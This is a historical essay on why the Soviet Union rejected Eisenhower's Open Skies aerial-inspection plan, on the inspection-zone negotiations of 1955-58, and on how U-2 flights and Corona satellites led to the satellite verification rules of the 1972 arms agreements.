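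Khrushchev complained at the buffet that both countries' intelligence services would benefit. Americans later attributed a slightly different objection to Moscow, that the United States would benefit more. Khrushchev did not say this, which would have meant admitting how much his government already knew about the United States and how much it concealed about itself. He came closest in his talk with Stassen, when he insisted that the Soviet Union did not want photographs of the United States or any other nation, implying that it would gain little in return for its own openness. He also said that the Americans should not try to look into everybody's "bedroom and garden".

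Americans were more explicit about the inequality. Dulles had noted it secretly before the offer, and in October 1956 the writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine said publicly that the exchange "would not be an equal bargain". Anyone could hire a private airplane and photograph 99 percent of American territory with little risk, and the writer was sure the Russians had done so long ago. American reconnaissance planes could not go far past the Soviet frontier without being shot down, and balloons with cameras depended on the wind.

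The writer gave no source for the 99 percent and admitted that Americans could not know what the Russians were thinking, yet he called the unequal bargain the real reason for Soviet resistance. His article is good evidence that the bargain was unequal, since he was writing for a magazine devoted to American airpower and had no motive to make excuses for Moscow. It is weaker evidence of what Khrushchev was thinking.

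The same article reports that during the fall and winter Soviet spokesmen began raising a more specific worry, calling the flights a "menace" that would simply give the US Air Force target identification. They were right that aerial photographs could be used to identify bombing targets, since the CIA's own journal described this use. Soviet planners already had good maps of America, so their own flights would have helped them much less with targeting.

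In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, Khrushchev's son Sergei recalls a brochure about Open Skies that Eisenhower had given his father in Geneva. Its photographs, taken from an altitude of six miles, showed the plan of a city, then houses, then cars, and finally a man reading a newspaper on a lounge chair in his courtyard. Khrushchev praised the technology when he showed his son the pictures, but according to Sergei, they also firmly convinced him to keep American planes out of Soviet skies. If Khrushchev had not yet seen the brochure when he refused at the buffet, it cannot explain that refusal, but it may have helped make it permanent.

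### Fear of revealing weakness

Sergei Khrushchev thought his father refused mainly to hide how weak the Soviet Union was. The other governments at Geneva took the refusal to mean that Moscow was concealing something very dangerous, but Sergei wrote that "the Soviets' secret was that they had nothing to hide." His father worried that Western governments might attack first with nuclear weapons if they found this out.

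*Peter Jones's "Open Skies"* (Jones 2014), a short account of his own book on the subject, reaches the same conclusion. Jones, a historian and former negotiator, writes that "we now know" the refusal came largely from fear that weakness would be exposed, but he cites no Soviet document for this in the account. A record of the leaders' private discussions in July 1955 would be much stronger evidence than Jones's statement or Sergei's memory. Sergei was about twenty at the time and wrote decades later, and his version makes his father look frightened rather than aggressive, which a son might prefer.

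Still, the explanation fits how Khrushchev behaved. A leader trying to hide weakness could be expected to advertise strength, and in the December speech that condemned aerial photography, Khrushchev also boasted of a recent hydrogen bomb test. He said the bomb had the power of millions of tons of ordinary explosives and that Soviet scientists could make it much more powerful. Sergei also recalled that when American spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, his father was reluctant to protest because he imagined the Americans laughing at Soviet impotence.

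The Soviet Union's fears of revealing its weakness and of being targeted would have reinforced each other, because a complete set of photographs would have shown both how few bombers it had and where to find them. This is the security danger in Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

Some Americans suspected that the regime had political weaknesses to hide as well. A writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine thought detailed pictures of forced-labor camps would have given the United States devastating propaganda. In *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington* (1957), Stassen says Soviet officials seemed ready to accept more inspection than before but unsure how it might affect the Soviet system. Both were guessing from the outside, and Khrushchev's remark about the bedroom and garden could refer to camps, airfields or national pride.

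### Inspection without disarmament

According to Lindley's *Cooperative Airborne Monitoring*, Soviet leaders' real objection was espionage, and they used the plan's lack of arms cuts as a public excuse. But Khrushchev made both arguments to Eisenhower in private before repeating them in public in December. He had no audience to impress in private, so the argument about arms cuts deserves some weight.

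Recent American behavior also gave Khrushchev reason to be suspicious. In 1952 the United States had proposed a ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million men for itself, the Soviet Union and China. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American officials were confident that the Communists would never agree. When Moscow accepted the figure in May 1955, Washington reconsidered, because the cuts would have forced it to abandon its overseas bases or leave them with skeleton forces. It then "placed a reservation" on all its earlier disarmament positions and asked for aerial inspection first. Khrushchev complained that December that the Americans had disavowed their own proposals as soon as the Soviet Union agreed to them. The British and French governments had a similar complaint, since their voters wanted actual reductions.

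Moscow might have refused the flights even in return for arms cuts. When Khrushchev met Stassen in April 1956, he asked whether the United States would match a Soviet cut of a million men. Stassen asked about inspection, and Khrushchev said that none would be needed. Later that year the American delegate at the United Nations stopped insisting that aerial inspection come before disarmament and offered to make it part of the disarmament process. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, did not respond directly. By then the Americans had also dropped the 1.5 million ceiling, so his silence is weak evidence that Moscow would have refused to trade flights for cuts. But the exchange with Stassen suggests that Khrushchev wanted reductions much more than he wanted a way to check them.

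Bulganin's complaint about bases abroad has a similar history. It was a sound criticism of Eisenhower's original offer, because photographs of the United States would not show bombers at American bases in other countries. But Bohlen's record of the buffet does not mention it, and Washington had offered by early October to extend the plan to overseas bases without changing Moscow's answer. Soviet leaders cared a great deal about the bases, but the troop ceiling they wanted would have largely removed them, and that was worth far more to Moscow than permission to photograph them.

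### The inspection Moscow offered

Moscow refused Open Skies but proposed another kind of inspection. The Soviet plan of 10 May would have allowed foreign inspectors at control posts inside the country, at railway junctions and other key points. Khrushchev urged this plan on Eisenhower at the buffet and offered a version of it again in his December speech. Soviet delegates put it into a draft resolution in March 1956. Eisenhower nevertheless wrote in his memoirs that the Soviets had refused to permit "any useful inspection system".

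The posts would have given warning of a war that began with the movement of armies. When Eisenhower objected that they would need too many inspectors, Khrushchev replied that the posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of forces. Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the same limitation. If planes or missiles struck first and troops mobilized afterward, an inspector at a railway junction would see the trains too late. Soviet officials also never made clear whether the inspectors could move around or what instruments and communications they would have.

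These limits probably made the posts more attractive to Moscow. An inspector at a known junction could count the tanks passing through but could not discover an airfield missing from Western maps. The posts would therefore have produced less collateral information than the flights and been less useful to bomber crews. The Soviet preference for posts is consistent with a fear of targeting or of exposing weakness, but hard to reconcile with a general objection to foreign inspectors.

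Nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have let the posts work as proposed. In August 1955 the United States added them to its own plan, with mobile inspectors and better instruments, but kept the flights that Moscow had already refused.

### Transparency and American power

Some scholars think Moscow was right to distrust the whole idea. Marquardt argues in *Transparency and American Primacy in World Politics* that American statesmen have long urged other countries to be open because openness helps keep the United States dominant. In his view, Washington uses calls for military transparency to discipline its rivals, which increases the tension that transparency is supposed to reduce.

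The aftermath of Geneva partly supports this argument. If Khrushchev had accepted, the United States would have gained more valuable information than the Soviet Union. When he refused, American diplomats could contrast American openness with Soviet secrecy, which Jones calls a valuable propaganda victory. Americans also took the refusal as a sign of bad intentions. If Jones and Sergei Khrushchev are right about the motive for refusing, this reading was mistaken, and an offer meant to calm fears of attack made the Soviet Union look more threatening than it was.

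Lindley has praised Marquardt's book, but he believes that Eisenhower was seeking a mutual benefit, whatever intelligence Admiral Radford hoped to gain. He notes that Walt Rostow and John Lewis Gaddis also consider the president sincere, while Jonathan Tucker sees a "public relations maneuver". Marquardt's argument does not depend on Eisenhower's sincerity, because a sincere offer can still favor the side that makes it.

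A better reply is that the flights would have given Moscow the warning of an attack that it needed. Soviet military newspapers had been warning for months about surprise attack in the atomic age. A hired plane might photograph an American airfield once, but detecting preparations for an attack requires regular pictures of the same places, including any that private pilots could not safely approach. Eisenhower offered as many flights as the Soviets wanted, with American help on the ground. Defense Secretary Wilson told the National Security Council that states would be less afraid if they knew where a potential enemy's forces were, and that applied to the Soviet Union as well.

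Regular flights over both countries would have made it harder for either to prepare an attack in secret, but they would have been riskier for the Soviet Union than for the United States. If the United States had attacked anyway, the flights would have given its bomber crews much better maps and Soviet crews only slightly better ones.

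## Attempts to make the exchange equal, 1955 to 1958

Because the Soviet Union would have given up more than the United States by allowing the flights, a deal needed either compensation for Moscow or a smaller exchange. Between 1955 and 1958 the two governments discussed troop cuts as compensation, a trial of the flights in one small area, and pairs of inspection zones of equal size. None led to an agreement.

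### Troop cuts as the price

Soviet delegates to the United Nations disarmament subcommittee refused to negotiate over an early-warning system until the two sides agreed on a troop ceiling. According to the 1956 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Moscow would allow the flights if the United States accepted a ceiling of 1.5 million troops and reduced its overseas bases. The writer thought Washington had led Moscow to demand more by showing how badly it wanted the flights.

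The Soviet demand for fewer American bases abroad made some strategic sense. These bases put American bomber crews closer to the targets that the flights would have helped them find. With fewer bases in use, the Soviet Union could have revealed more about itself at less risk.

The two sides could not agree whether equal ceilings were fair. In April 1957 Soviet delegates pointed out that their country had much more territory and longer frontiers to defend. Stassen replied, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, that the United States had allies to protect and relied on natural resources in distant parts of the world. He said it would not accept a lower ceiling than the Soviet one.

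The General Assembly endorsed Open Skies in December 1955 by 56 votes to 7, but its resolution also called for any disarmament that could already be carried out with safeguards. In response, the United States proposed a ceiling of 2.5 million men in March 1956, a cut of about 14 percent, and persuaded Britain and France to drop the 1.5 million figure from their joint plan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet delegates were furious. The meetings became so fruitless that when someone proposed another, the French delegate, Jules Moch, asked, "Why?" That summer, Moch and his British colleague publicly returned to 1.5 million as the final goal.

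The gap then narrowed. In July 1956 the Soviet Union accepted 2.5 million as a first step, though without the American conditions, and in 1957 it reaffirmed that figure, with 1 to 1.5 million to follow in a second stage. Stassen's memorandum offered to consider 2.1 million after the first stage and raised the possibility of 1.7 million later, only 200,000 above the top of the Soviet range. However, each American reduction depended on the success of the one before it and on more inspection, so Moscow would have had to open more of its territory before it received the cuts it wanted. The cuts might also have had little effect on the bases. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Stassen did not think going below 2.5 million would require the United States to withdraw from Europe or any other region it considered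 vital.

### A trial area without secrets

In March 1956 the United States also proposed testing the inspections in an area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles, at most about a third of one percent of the Soviet Union's area. According to Boulden, the test area would contain no sensitive installations, but it would include a naval installation, an air force unit and an army combat unit for inspectors to examine.

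A trial on this scale would have exposed almost nothing that Moscow wanted to hide, but it would also have given no warning of an attack, which could have come from anywhere else. It could only have shown that the method worked. A successful trial would have answered the Soviet leaders' argument that cameras would find little in so vast a country, but it would have strengthened their other argument, that the cameras would help American bombers find their targets.

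Gromyko complained that the American paper separated control from any practical disarmament. That summer, the United States hinted that it would settle for photographing a token part of the Soviet Union, but he gave no direct reply.

### Equal areas with unequal contents

The Soviet Union made the next move on 17 November 1956, while Soviet troops were in Hungary and British and French forces were in Egypt. Bulganin sent Eisenhower a declaration that offered to consider aerial photography in Europe, in a zone extending 800 kilometers east and west of the line between the forces of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The zone's eastern edge fell close to the Soviet Union's western border, so most of the land that Western aircraft could have photographed belonged to Moscow's allies. Soviet aircraft could have photographed the American forces in West Germany.

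The United States proposed two zones on 9 April 1957. One covered Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East. The other, in Europe, ran from the 45th parallel to the North Pole between 5 and 30 degrees east, so it reached into the Soviet Union almost as far as Leningrad and Kiev. Moscow objected that this zone contained much more of the Warsaw Pact than of NATO.

On 30 April the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, made a counter-proposal. He moved the European zone westward, so that it took in only a thin strip of Soviet territory, and greatly enlarged the zone in the Far East. *Russian Plan*, a newspaper report from that day, says he described the offer as a step to meet the Western powers half-way. In the eastern zone the two countries would open almost exactly the same area, but Stassen's memorandum shows how different the contents were:

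| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Area in the zone | 7,129,000 square kilometers | 7,063,000 square kilometers |
| Share of national territory | 32 percent | 77 percent |
| Contents, according to Stassen | Less developed land with relatively few military forces | Nuclear test sites, a major atomic plant, many large air bases and key defense industries |

Stassen suggested that fair zones should have similar areas, similar shares of each country's territory and comparable military significance. The United States and the Soviet Union could not meet both of the first two conditions by themselves, because the Soviet Union was more than twice as large. A third of the Soviet Union was about 7.4 million square kilometers, while a third of the United States was only about 3.1 million. Canadian land could have made up the difference, and the American proposals included Canada. But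 much of that land would have been northern wilderness, making it harder to match the zones in military significance.

Even if the zones had contained the same number of airfields, the two sides would not have learned the same amount, because Moscow already knew more about the American ones. In the earlier example of two states with 100 facts each, the closed state had 80 left to reveal and the open state only 10. If those facts are spread evenly, the closed state reveals 8 of them by opening 10 percent of its territory, while the open state has to open 80 percent to reveal as many. By this measure, opening 77 percent of the United States in return for 32 percent of the Soviet Union was not obviously unfair.

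Stassen recognized part of this argument. When Eisenhower asked on 23 May how much of the United States would be open to Soviet inspectors, Stassen reminded the National Security Council that the country was already much more open than the Soviet Union. He still wanted to keep the American heartland closed until the Soviets opened theirs, probably in the last stages of disarmament.

The Soviet offer was also more useful than its contents suggest, because flights over an area with few secrets could still provide warning of an attack. The CIA's *Intelligence Appraisal of the Soviet Aerial Inspection Proposal of 26 April* (1957) found that the land east of Lake Baikal was probably essential for an effective surprise attack on the continental United States, because Soviet bombers had limited range and this was the logical place to stage them. Few bombers were permanently based there, but frequent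 flights might have detected others arriving. The CIA cautioned that bombers could move in and out at short notice, and the Soviet offer did not settle how often the flights would take place.

The European zone was harder to agree on. Stassen said the American version covered the areas where about 75 percent of Soviet forces were then deployed, though he admitted those forces could move. American officials disliked the Soviet version because its middle line lay near the border between the two Germanys and seemed to make Germany's division permanent. Every country inside the zone also had to consent. NATO's military planners said in 1957 that the zone had to reach at least 35 degrees east to be acceptable, farther into the Soviet Union than the line Moscow had just refused.

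### The Arctic

In mid-May 1957 Dulles suggested starting in the Arctic, which had little political significance and few important installations. At the end of the month he said Washington would take a substantial zone "wherever we can get it quickly".

The formal Western offer of 2 August was less flexible. It first proposed a zone covering all of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union. If Moscow refused, the West offered a smaller zone covering all American, Canadian, Soviet, Danish and Norwegian territory north of the Arctic Circle. In Europe, the West proposed a zone from the Atlantic to 60 degrees east, near the Urals, or a smaller one that still included some Soviet territory. Moscow could not accept the Arctic zone without also accepting one in Europe.

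In its reply of 27 August, the Soviet Union called the offer a trick to collect reconnaissance data for an aggressive war and complained that it left out American bases abroad. The Soviets added that flights over "barren, sparsely-inhabited stretches of the Arctic" would reveal nothing useful for disarmament or for preventing a surprise attack.

Moscow was right that the region contained little, which was partly why Dulles had chosen it. But American intelligence still lacked exact positions for many of the airfields there. Stassen had also told the National Security Council that he wanted the zone to include installations on the Kola Peninsula, next to Norway. The Soviets would have gained less from photographing northern Canada.

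In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the Security Council that American bombers with nuclear weapons were flying over the Arctic toward its territory. The United States replied with a resolution for an Arctic inspection zone, enlarged to include most of Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East. This time it did not also require a European zone. Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld spoke in favor, which was unusual. On 2 May ten of the Council's eleven members voted for the resolution, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

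The Soviet Union's refusal to allow inspection of the route was consistent with its complaint about the bombers. It had asked the United States to stop the flights, and inspection would have let them continue. The zone also left out every American base south of the Canadian border, so Soviet inspectors could not have watched bombers take off there. American inspectors would have seen the northern airfields from which Soviet bombers could most easily reach the United States.

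### The Surprise Attack Conference

Eisenhower then proposed that experts study the problem, and Khrushchev agreed. Experts from five NATO and five Warsaw Pact countries met in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December 1958. The CIA's *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958), a staff paper from September, predicted that the Soviet delegates would avoid any system covering all of the United States and the Soviet Union, partly because they would be reluctant to lose their advantage in military information.

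The delegations never agreed on an agenda. The Americans wanted to discuss methods of observation, including a complete aerial survey to monitor long-range bombers, with inspectors on the ground at military airfields. The Soviets wanted to discuss inspection together with disarmament. Much as in 1957, they proposed a nuclear-free zone in Central Europe, with aerial inspection both there and in a zone covering eastern Siberia and the western half of the United States. Moscow refused to consider its zones separately, just as the West had refused to separate its own in August 1957.

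Boulden considers the Soviet approach to inspection narrow, but it included a new way to limit collateral information. Each country would photograph its own territory with representatives of the other side on board, and a joint center would process and interpret the pictures. The visiting side would have had less freedom to look for bombing targets, but it would have depended on the host to photograph everything that mattered.

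On the last day the Soviet delegate, Vassily Kuznetsov, accused the West of using the conference to gather military information, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*. Sobolev (1959), in *Question of Measures to Prevent Surprise Attack*, told the United Nations that the Soviet government had nevertheless asked to resume in January, but the conference never met again.

By then American officials had come closer to Khrushchev's view that inspection had to be combined with arms cuts. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III* reports that the Western side expected future talks to include disarmament. The scientist George Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that inspectors had no way to monitor missile submarines, and that nuclear disarmament would protect better against surprise attack.

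### Whether a deal was near

In *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, Marc Trachtenberg argues that serious nuclear arms control was never within reach in these years. American war plans assumed that the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons. That strategy could work only while the country was well ahead, and Moscow would not accept a treaty that kept it behind. He concludes that American officials, especially Dulles, made their proposals mainly to influence public opinion. The August 1957 terms fit this interpretation, since a government eager to begin anywhere would have let Moscow accept the Arctic alone. Washington dropped the European condition in 1958, but in a public debate where it had good reason to expect a veto.

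The Soviet Union could also gain from talks that produced no agreement. In its 1958 paper, the CIA noted that the conference might help Moscow put popular pressure on Western governments. The agency doubted that Soviet leaders had yet decided whether an effective inspection system was in their interest.

Boulden, by contrast, thinks the exchange of European proposals in the spring of 1957 brought an inspection agreement within reach. The private American records give her some support. Stassen told the National Security Council that the Soviet delegates had dropped their propaganda, were talking plainly, and no longer insisted on closing every American base overseas. Eisenhower said the United States had to answer Soviet offers with offers of its own. "We have got to do something," he told the meeting. The *Department of State Position Paper* planned the retreat to a limited zone in advance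 "in order to start an inspection technique", which suggests that at least some officials wanted Moscow to accept.

The bargaining in the spring of 1957 was probably genuine, but a deal was not close. The Soviet Union had offered to open nearly a third of its territory, which would have been reckless if it wanted only publicity, because the United States might have accepted. But it kept its most important regions closed, and NATO's planners wanted to see even more of those regions than the Soviets had already refused to show. Trachtenberg's argument is strong for a treaty that would have frozen the nuclear balance, but weaker for an exchange of flights over Siberia and the American West, which would have left both arsenals as they were.

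A smaller exchange of that kind probably had the best chance of success. In early 1958 Stassen proposed an inspection zone covering eastern Siberia, the Arctic, western Canada and only the northwestern United States, along with a separate zone in Europe and a two-year halt to nuclear tests. The administration still had not settled on a new position by late March, when the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests.

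## How satellites made consent less necessary

While diplomats argued over inspection zones, the United States was already photographing the Soviet Union without permission. Eisenhower had planned for a refusal. The CIA's official history of the U-2 spy plane (1992) quotes him as saying, while Open Skies was still under consideration, "if they don't accept it, we'll fly the U-2." Satellites took over the photography in 1960, and in 1972 the two governments agreed in writing not to interfere with each other's satellites.

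### The U-2 and the bomber gap

Before the U-2 was ready, the US Air Force tried balloons. Early in 1956 it released 516 balloons carrying cameras to drift across Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and China. Only 34 brought back useful photographs. Moscow protested and put captured balloons on display, and Eisenhower stopped the project because he thought the pictures were not worth the offense the flights caused.

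U-2s first crossed Soviet territory on 4 July 1956, flying above 69,000 feet, where Soviet fighters could not reach them. The CIA had assured Eisenhower that Soviet radar would hardly detect them. But on 10 July the Soviet government sent a protest detailing the routes of the first two flights, and Eisenhower halted the program that evening. He told the CIA's director that if Soviet planes did the same over the United States, "the reaction would be drastic". He also worried that Americans would be shocked to learn that their country had violated international law. Eisenhower later allowed more flights but approved each one himself, so U-2s made only 24 deep flights over the Soviet Union in four years. They covered about 1.3 million square miles, or 15 percent of the country.

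The pilots first looked for bombers. At an air show in 1955, ten new Bison heavy bombers had flown past, circled out of sight and flown past again, so foreign observers counted them more than once. Western analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have 800 by 1960. Early in 1956 the Air Force chief of staff, Nathan Twining, told senators that the Soviets already had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s. This supposed Soviet lead became known as the bomber gap.

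The flights of July 1956 covered nine long-range bomber bases, and analysts found no Bisons at any of them. According to the CIA, this evidence allowed the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. The official estimates changed more slowly. Bisons might have been at bases that no U-2 had photographed, and in November 1957 a national intelligence estimate still expected 150 to 250 heavy bombers by 1958. Howard Stoertz, who joined the estimating staff in 1956, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that over the next two years analysts gradually noticed that the expected bombers were not reaching military units or coming out of the factories. The Soviet Union eventually built about 93 Bisons.

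Eisenhower used the U-2 flights to resist buying more bombers, but the photographs also had the military use that Khrushchev had predicted, because they made the air force's existing bombers more dangerous. Before the flights, most American information about Soviet targets dated from the Second World War or shortly after it. The CIA counts the improvement in targeting among the U-2's greatest contributions, because the pictures revealed new targets, gave their exact positions and showed planners which air defenses the bombers would have to avoid.

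For four years Khrushchev could do little about the flights. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, his aide Oleg Troyanovsky supported Sergei Khrushchev's recollection that his father was reluctant to protest. Troyanovsky quoted the Soviet leader as saying "we can't shoot them down". Moscow did send formal protests, so this account probably explains its long silences better than its overall policy. The account fits Khrushchev's 1959 visit to the United States, when he spent days with Eisenhower and never mentioned the flights.

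On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. American officials said the plane had been studying the weather, and Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet hands. The affair wrecked a summit in Paris that month, and Eisenhower ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

### Corona and the missile gap

By then Americans were worried about Soviet missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev later boasted that his country was producing missiles like sausages. Troyanovsky said the boast was untrue at first and that bluffing was part of Khrushchev's strategy. U-2 pilots searched long stretches of the Soviet railway network for ICBMs outside the known test sites, and the CIA concluded from their pictures that Moscow was not running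 a crash program. But with 85 percent of the country unphotographed, nobody could rule out missiles elsewhere.

Corona, the first American photographic satellite, made that search much more complete. It took pictures on film and dropped the film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in midair over the Pacific. The first 13 missions returned no usable pictures. The mission launched on 18 August 1960 photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, according to *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights put together.

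Corona's early pictures had a resolution of about 40 feet, good enough to find an airfield but not to study the planes on it. When the program ended in May 1972, Corona had flown 145 missions and its resolution had improved to between 5 and 7 feet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* gives a slightly coarser figure, 6 to 10 feet, and reports that a late mission could stay up for 19 days and photograph 8.4 million square nautical miles, more than the area of the Soviet Union.

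American estimates of the Soviet ICBM force fell as the evidence improved:

| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers actually in place |

The August 1960 estimate, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, followed an "extensive re-examination" of the evidence on ICBM production and deployment, but the agencies' figures still differed by a factor of four. Corona's photographs did most to settle the argument a year later, though Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for the West, had also reported that the Soviet force was small.

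In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced that American nuclear forces were superior to the Soviet Union's. He meant Moscow to understand that Washington knew how few missiles the Soviets had. Khrushchev had refused Open Skies largely to avoid this kind of exposure, if his son and Jones are right about his motives. Many historians think this exposure was one of the reasons he sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

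The CIA argues that the U-2 kept the United States from beginning a costly arms race, but the agency is judging its own program, and its claim is only partly convincing. Better intelligence helped Eisenhower resist some demands for more weapons. But the United States built about 750 B-52s, and the Kennedy administration deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the missile gap did not exist.

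### Why Moscow tolerated satellites

American officials had wanted a legal precedent for satellites since before the Geneva summit. In May 1955 the National Security Council approved a scientific satellite program, partly to establish the principle of "freedom of space". The Soviet Union set the precedent first, in October 1957, when Sputnik passed over the United States and many other countries without their permission and no government protested a violation of its territory. Four days after the launch, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn".

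Sputnik's precedent did not immediately end Soviet objections to spy satellites. In 1962 Soviet diplomats at the United Nations proposed a declaration condemning the use of satellites to collect intelligence over foreign countries. They dropped this demand in 1963, when the Soviet Union already had its own photographic satellites, the first of which had succeeded in 1962. In 1964 Khrushchev told former American senator William Benton that the United States could use satellites instead of flying U-2s over Cuba, and offered to show him Soviet pictures. The timing suggests that having its own photographic satellites did more to change Moscow's position than Sputnik's precedent had.

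Satellites were also harder to forbid than aircraft. A plane can go around a country, but a satellite in a near-polar orbit passes over almost every country as the planet turns. A ban on satellites crossing foreign territory would have ended the Soviet space program as well as the American one. Satellites also carried no pilot who could be captured and put on trial, and the Soviet Union at first had no weapon that could reach them.

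Neither government publicly discussed its spy satellites, so Soviet leaders could put up with American photography without appearing to have agreed to it. The exchange was still unequal, but Washington no longer had to persuade the Soviet Union that equal access was fair.

### The test ban and the failed freeze

American negotiators could now look for agreements that needed little or no access to Soviet territory. The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect radioactive debris, sound waves or a flash. It left underground tests legal because the two sides had failed to agree on inspections to distinguish them from earthquakes.

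That failure appeared to be over the number of inspections allowed each year. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three annually. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that this would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. The United States came down to seven in February 1963, and the Soviet Union stayed at three. In April Khrushchev complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections, only for the Americans to ask for more.

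A compromise at five inspections might not have ended the dispute. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and one is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 6 percent chance of including the test and seven have a 14 percent chance, neither of which would deter a determined cheat. Inspectors would do much better if seismic records and other intelligence helped them pick the right tremor and if they could search a wide enough area. But the two governments had not agreed on how inspectors would choose sites or how much ground they could search, and Soviet negotiators wanted to settle the number of inspections first.

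According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the American Vela satellites, which watched for the flash of a nuclear explosion, were in effect the first used to verify a treaty. The first pair went up in October 1963, two months after the treaty was signed, so the negotiators had relied mainly on air-sampling aircraft and ground stations.

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic missiles, bombers and missile defenses. The proposal failed, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. In their model, unilateral monitoring had become good enough to deter cheating, so the Soviet Union did not have to open itself up. By 1968 American analysts were confident enough to write that the Soviets had started no new ICBM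 complexes in the past year. According to The Space Review, they could say this because they were sure the Corona satellites would have found one.

The 1964 proposal would also have frozen the characteristics of missiles, which would have required inspectors at factories, while the SALT negotiators concentrated on things that could be counted from orbit. In 1964 the United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have made that lead permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more ICBM launchers than the United States. Better cameras help explain why Washington could accept a deal without inspectors, but they cannot explain why Moscow became willing to stop building.

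Some obstacles had nothing to do with monitoring. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) says that talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 could advance only after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to deny West Germany an independent nuclear capability. The Soviet Union had feared that a planned NATO nuclear force would bring West Germany closer to the bomb.

### The rules of 1972

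Both agreements of May 1972 relied on "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own remote monitoring systems, chiefly satellites. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defense sites. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither provided for inspections, but both contained the same three rules.

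Each state could use its national technical means to check compliance, as long as it followed generally recognized principles of international law. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede monitoring. Neither had to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue, but a government could not start covering missile silos to hide them.

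These rules required limited cooperation. Moscow had only to refrain from attacking satellites or hiding its launchers from them, and its own satellites received the same protection. It did not have to admit foreigners or hand over documents.

The agreements never mentioned satellites by name. In 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, had suggested building an open satellite solely to verify arms agreements, so that the spy satellites would not have to be discussed. The Space Review reports that the administration turned him down. American officials kept using the euphemism in public, and no president acknowledged photographic spy satellites until Jimmy Carter did in 1978. Early in 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that existing monitoring practices were legal, but Soviet negotiators said the article was already adequate. An officer at the National Reconnaissance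 Office worried that Moscow might later use the article's vague wording to challenge the satellites.

The people who ran the satellites were also less sure of them than the negotiators were. One wrote that their office's main concern was to moderate the "patent optimism regarding verification" in the policy studies it reviewed. A new missile-defense site would be easy to spot, but mobile defenses might be hidden in built-up areas. The office thought that searching those areas twice every six months might require launching six of its new Hexagon satellites a year instead of four, at an additional cost of $96 million.

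Both sides soon complained about concealment. The United States put shelters over Minuteman silos during construction work, and Soviet officials objected that the shelters blocked their satellites' view. American officials objected when Soviet concealment increased in 1974. The two governments took these complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum the ABM Treaty had created, and settled several of them there. Critics in Washington were not satisfied, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned that incremental violations could together change the military balance.

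### Counting launchers

The Interim Agreement limited launchers, meaning silos in the ground and tubes on submarines. A silo takes a long time to dig and stays in place, so analysts could compare photographs from one month to the next. They had no comparable way to count spare missiles in warehouses, so the negotiators left stored missiles out, assuming that a missile without a launcher was much less useful. This was reasonable for large missiles in silos, because silos would have been slow to reload during a nuclear war.

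Satellites could photograph missile silos but could not count the warheads inside the missiles, and the number of launchers was a poor guide to the number of warheads. Both countries were interested in putting several warheads on one missile and aiming each at a different target. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, says that the new Minuteman III would roughly double the number of warheads in the US land-based force, from about 1,100 to 2,100, without adding launchers.

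A ban on testing missiles with multiple warheads would have been easier to monitor than a ban on owning them. According to the same talking points, the Soviets wanted to limit production and deployment but would not allow the inspections needed to check those limits. A test ban was still difficult to write, because the missiles release several objects in space, as American spy satellites did when they sent film back to Earth. The Space Review describes the National Reconnaissance Office's failed attempt to define a ban that would cover the missiles but not the satellites.

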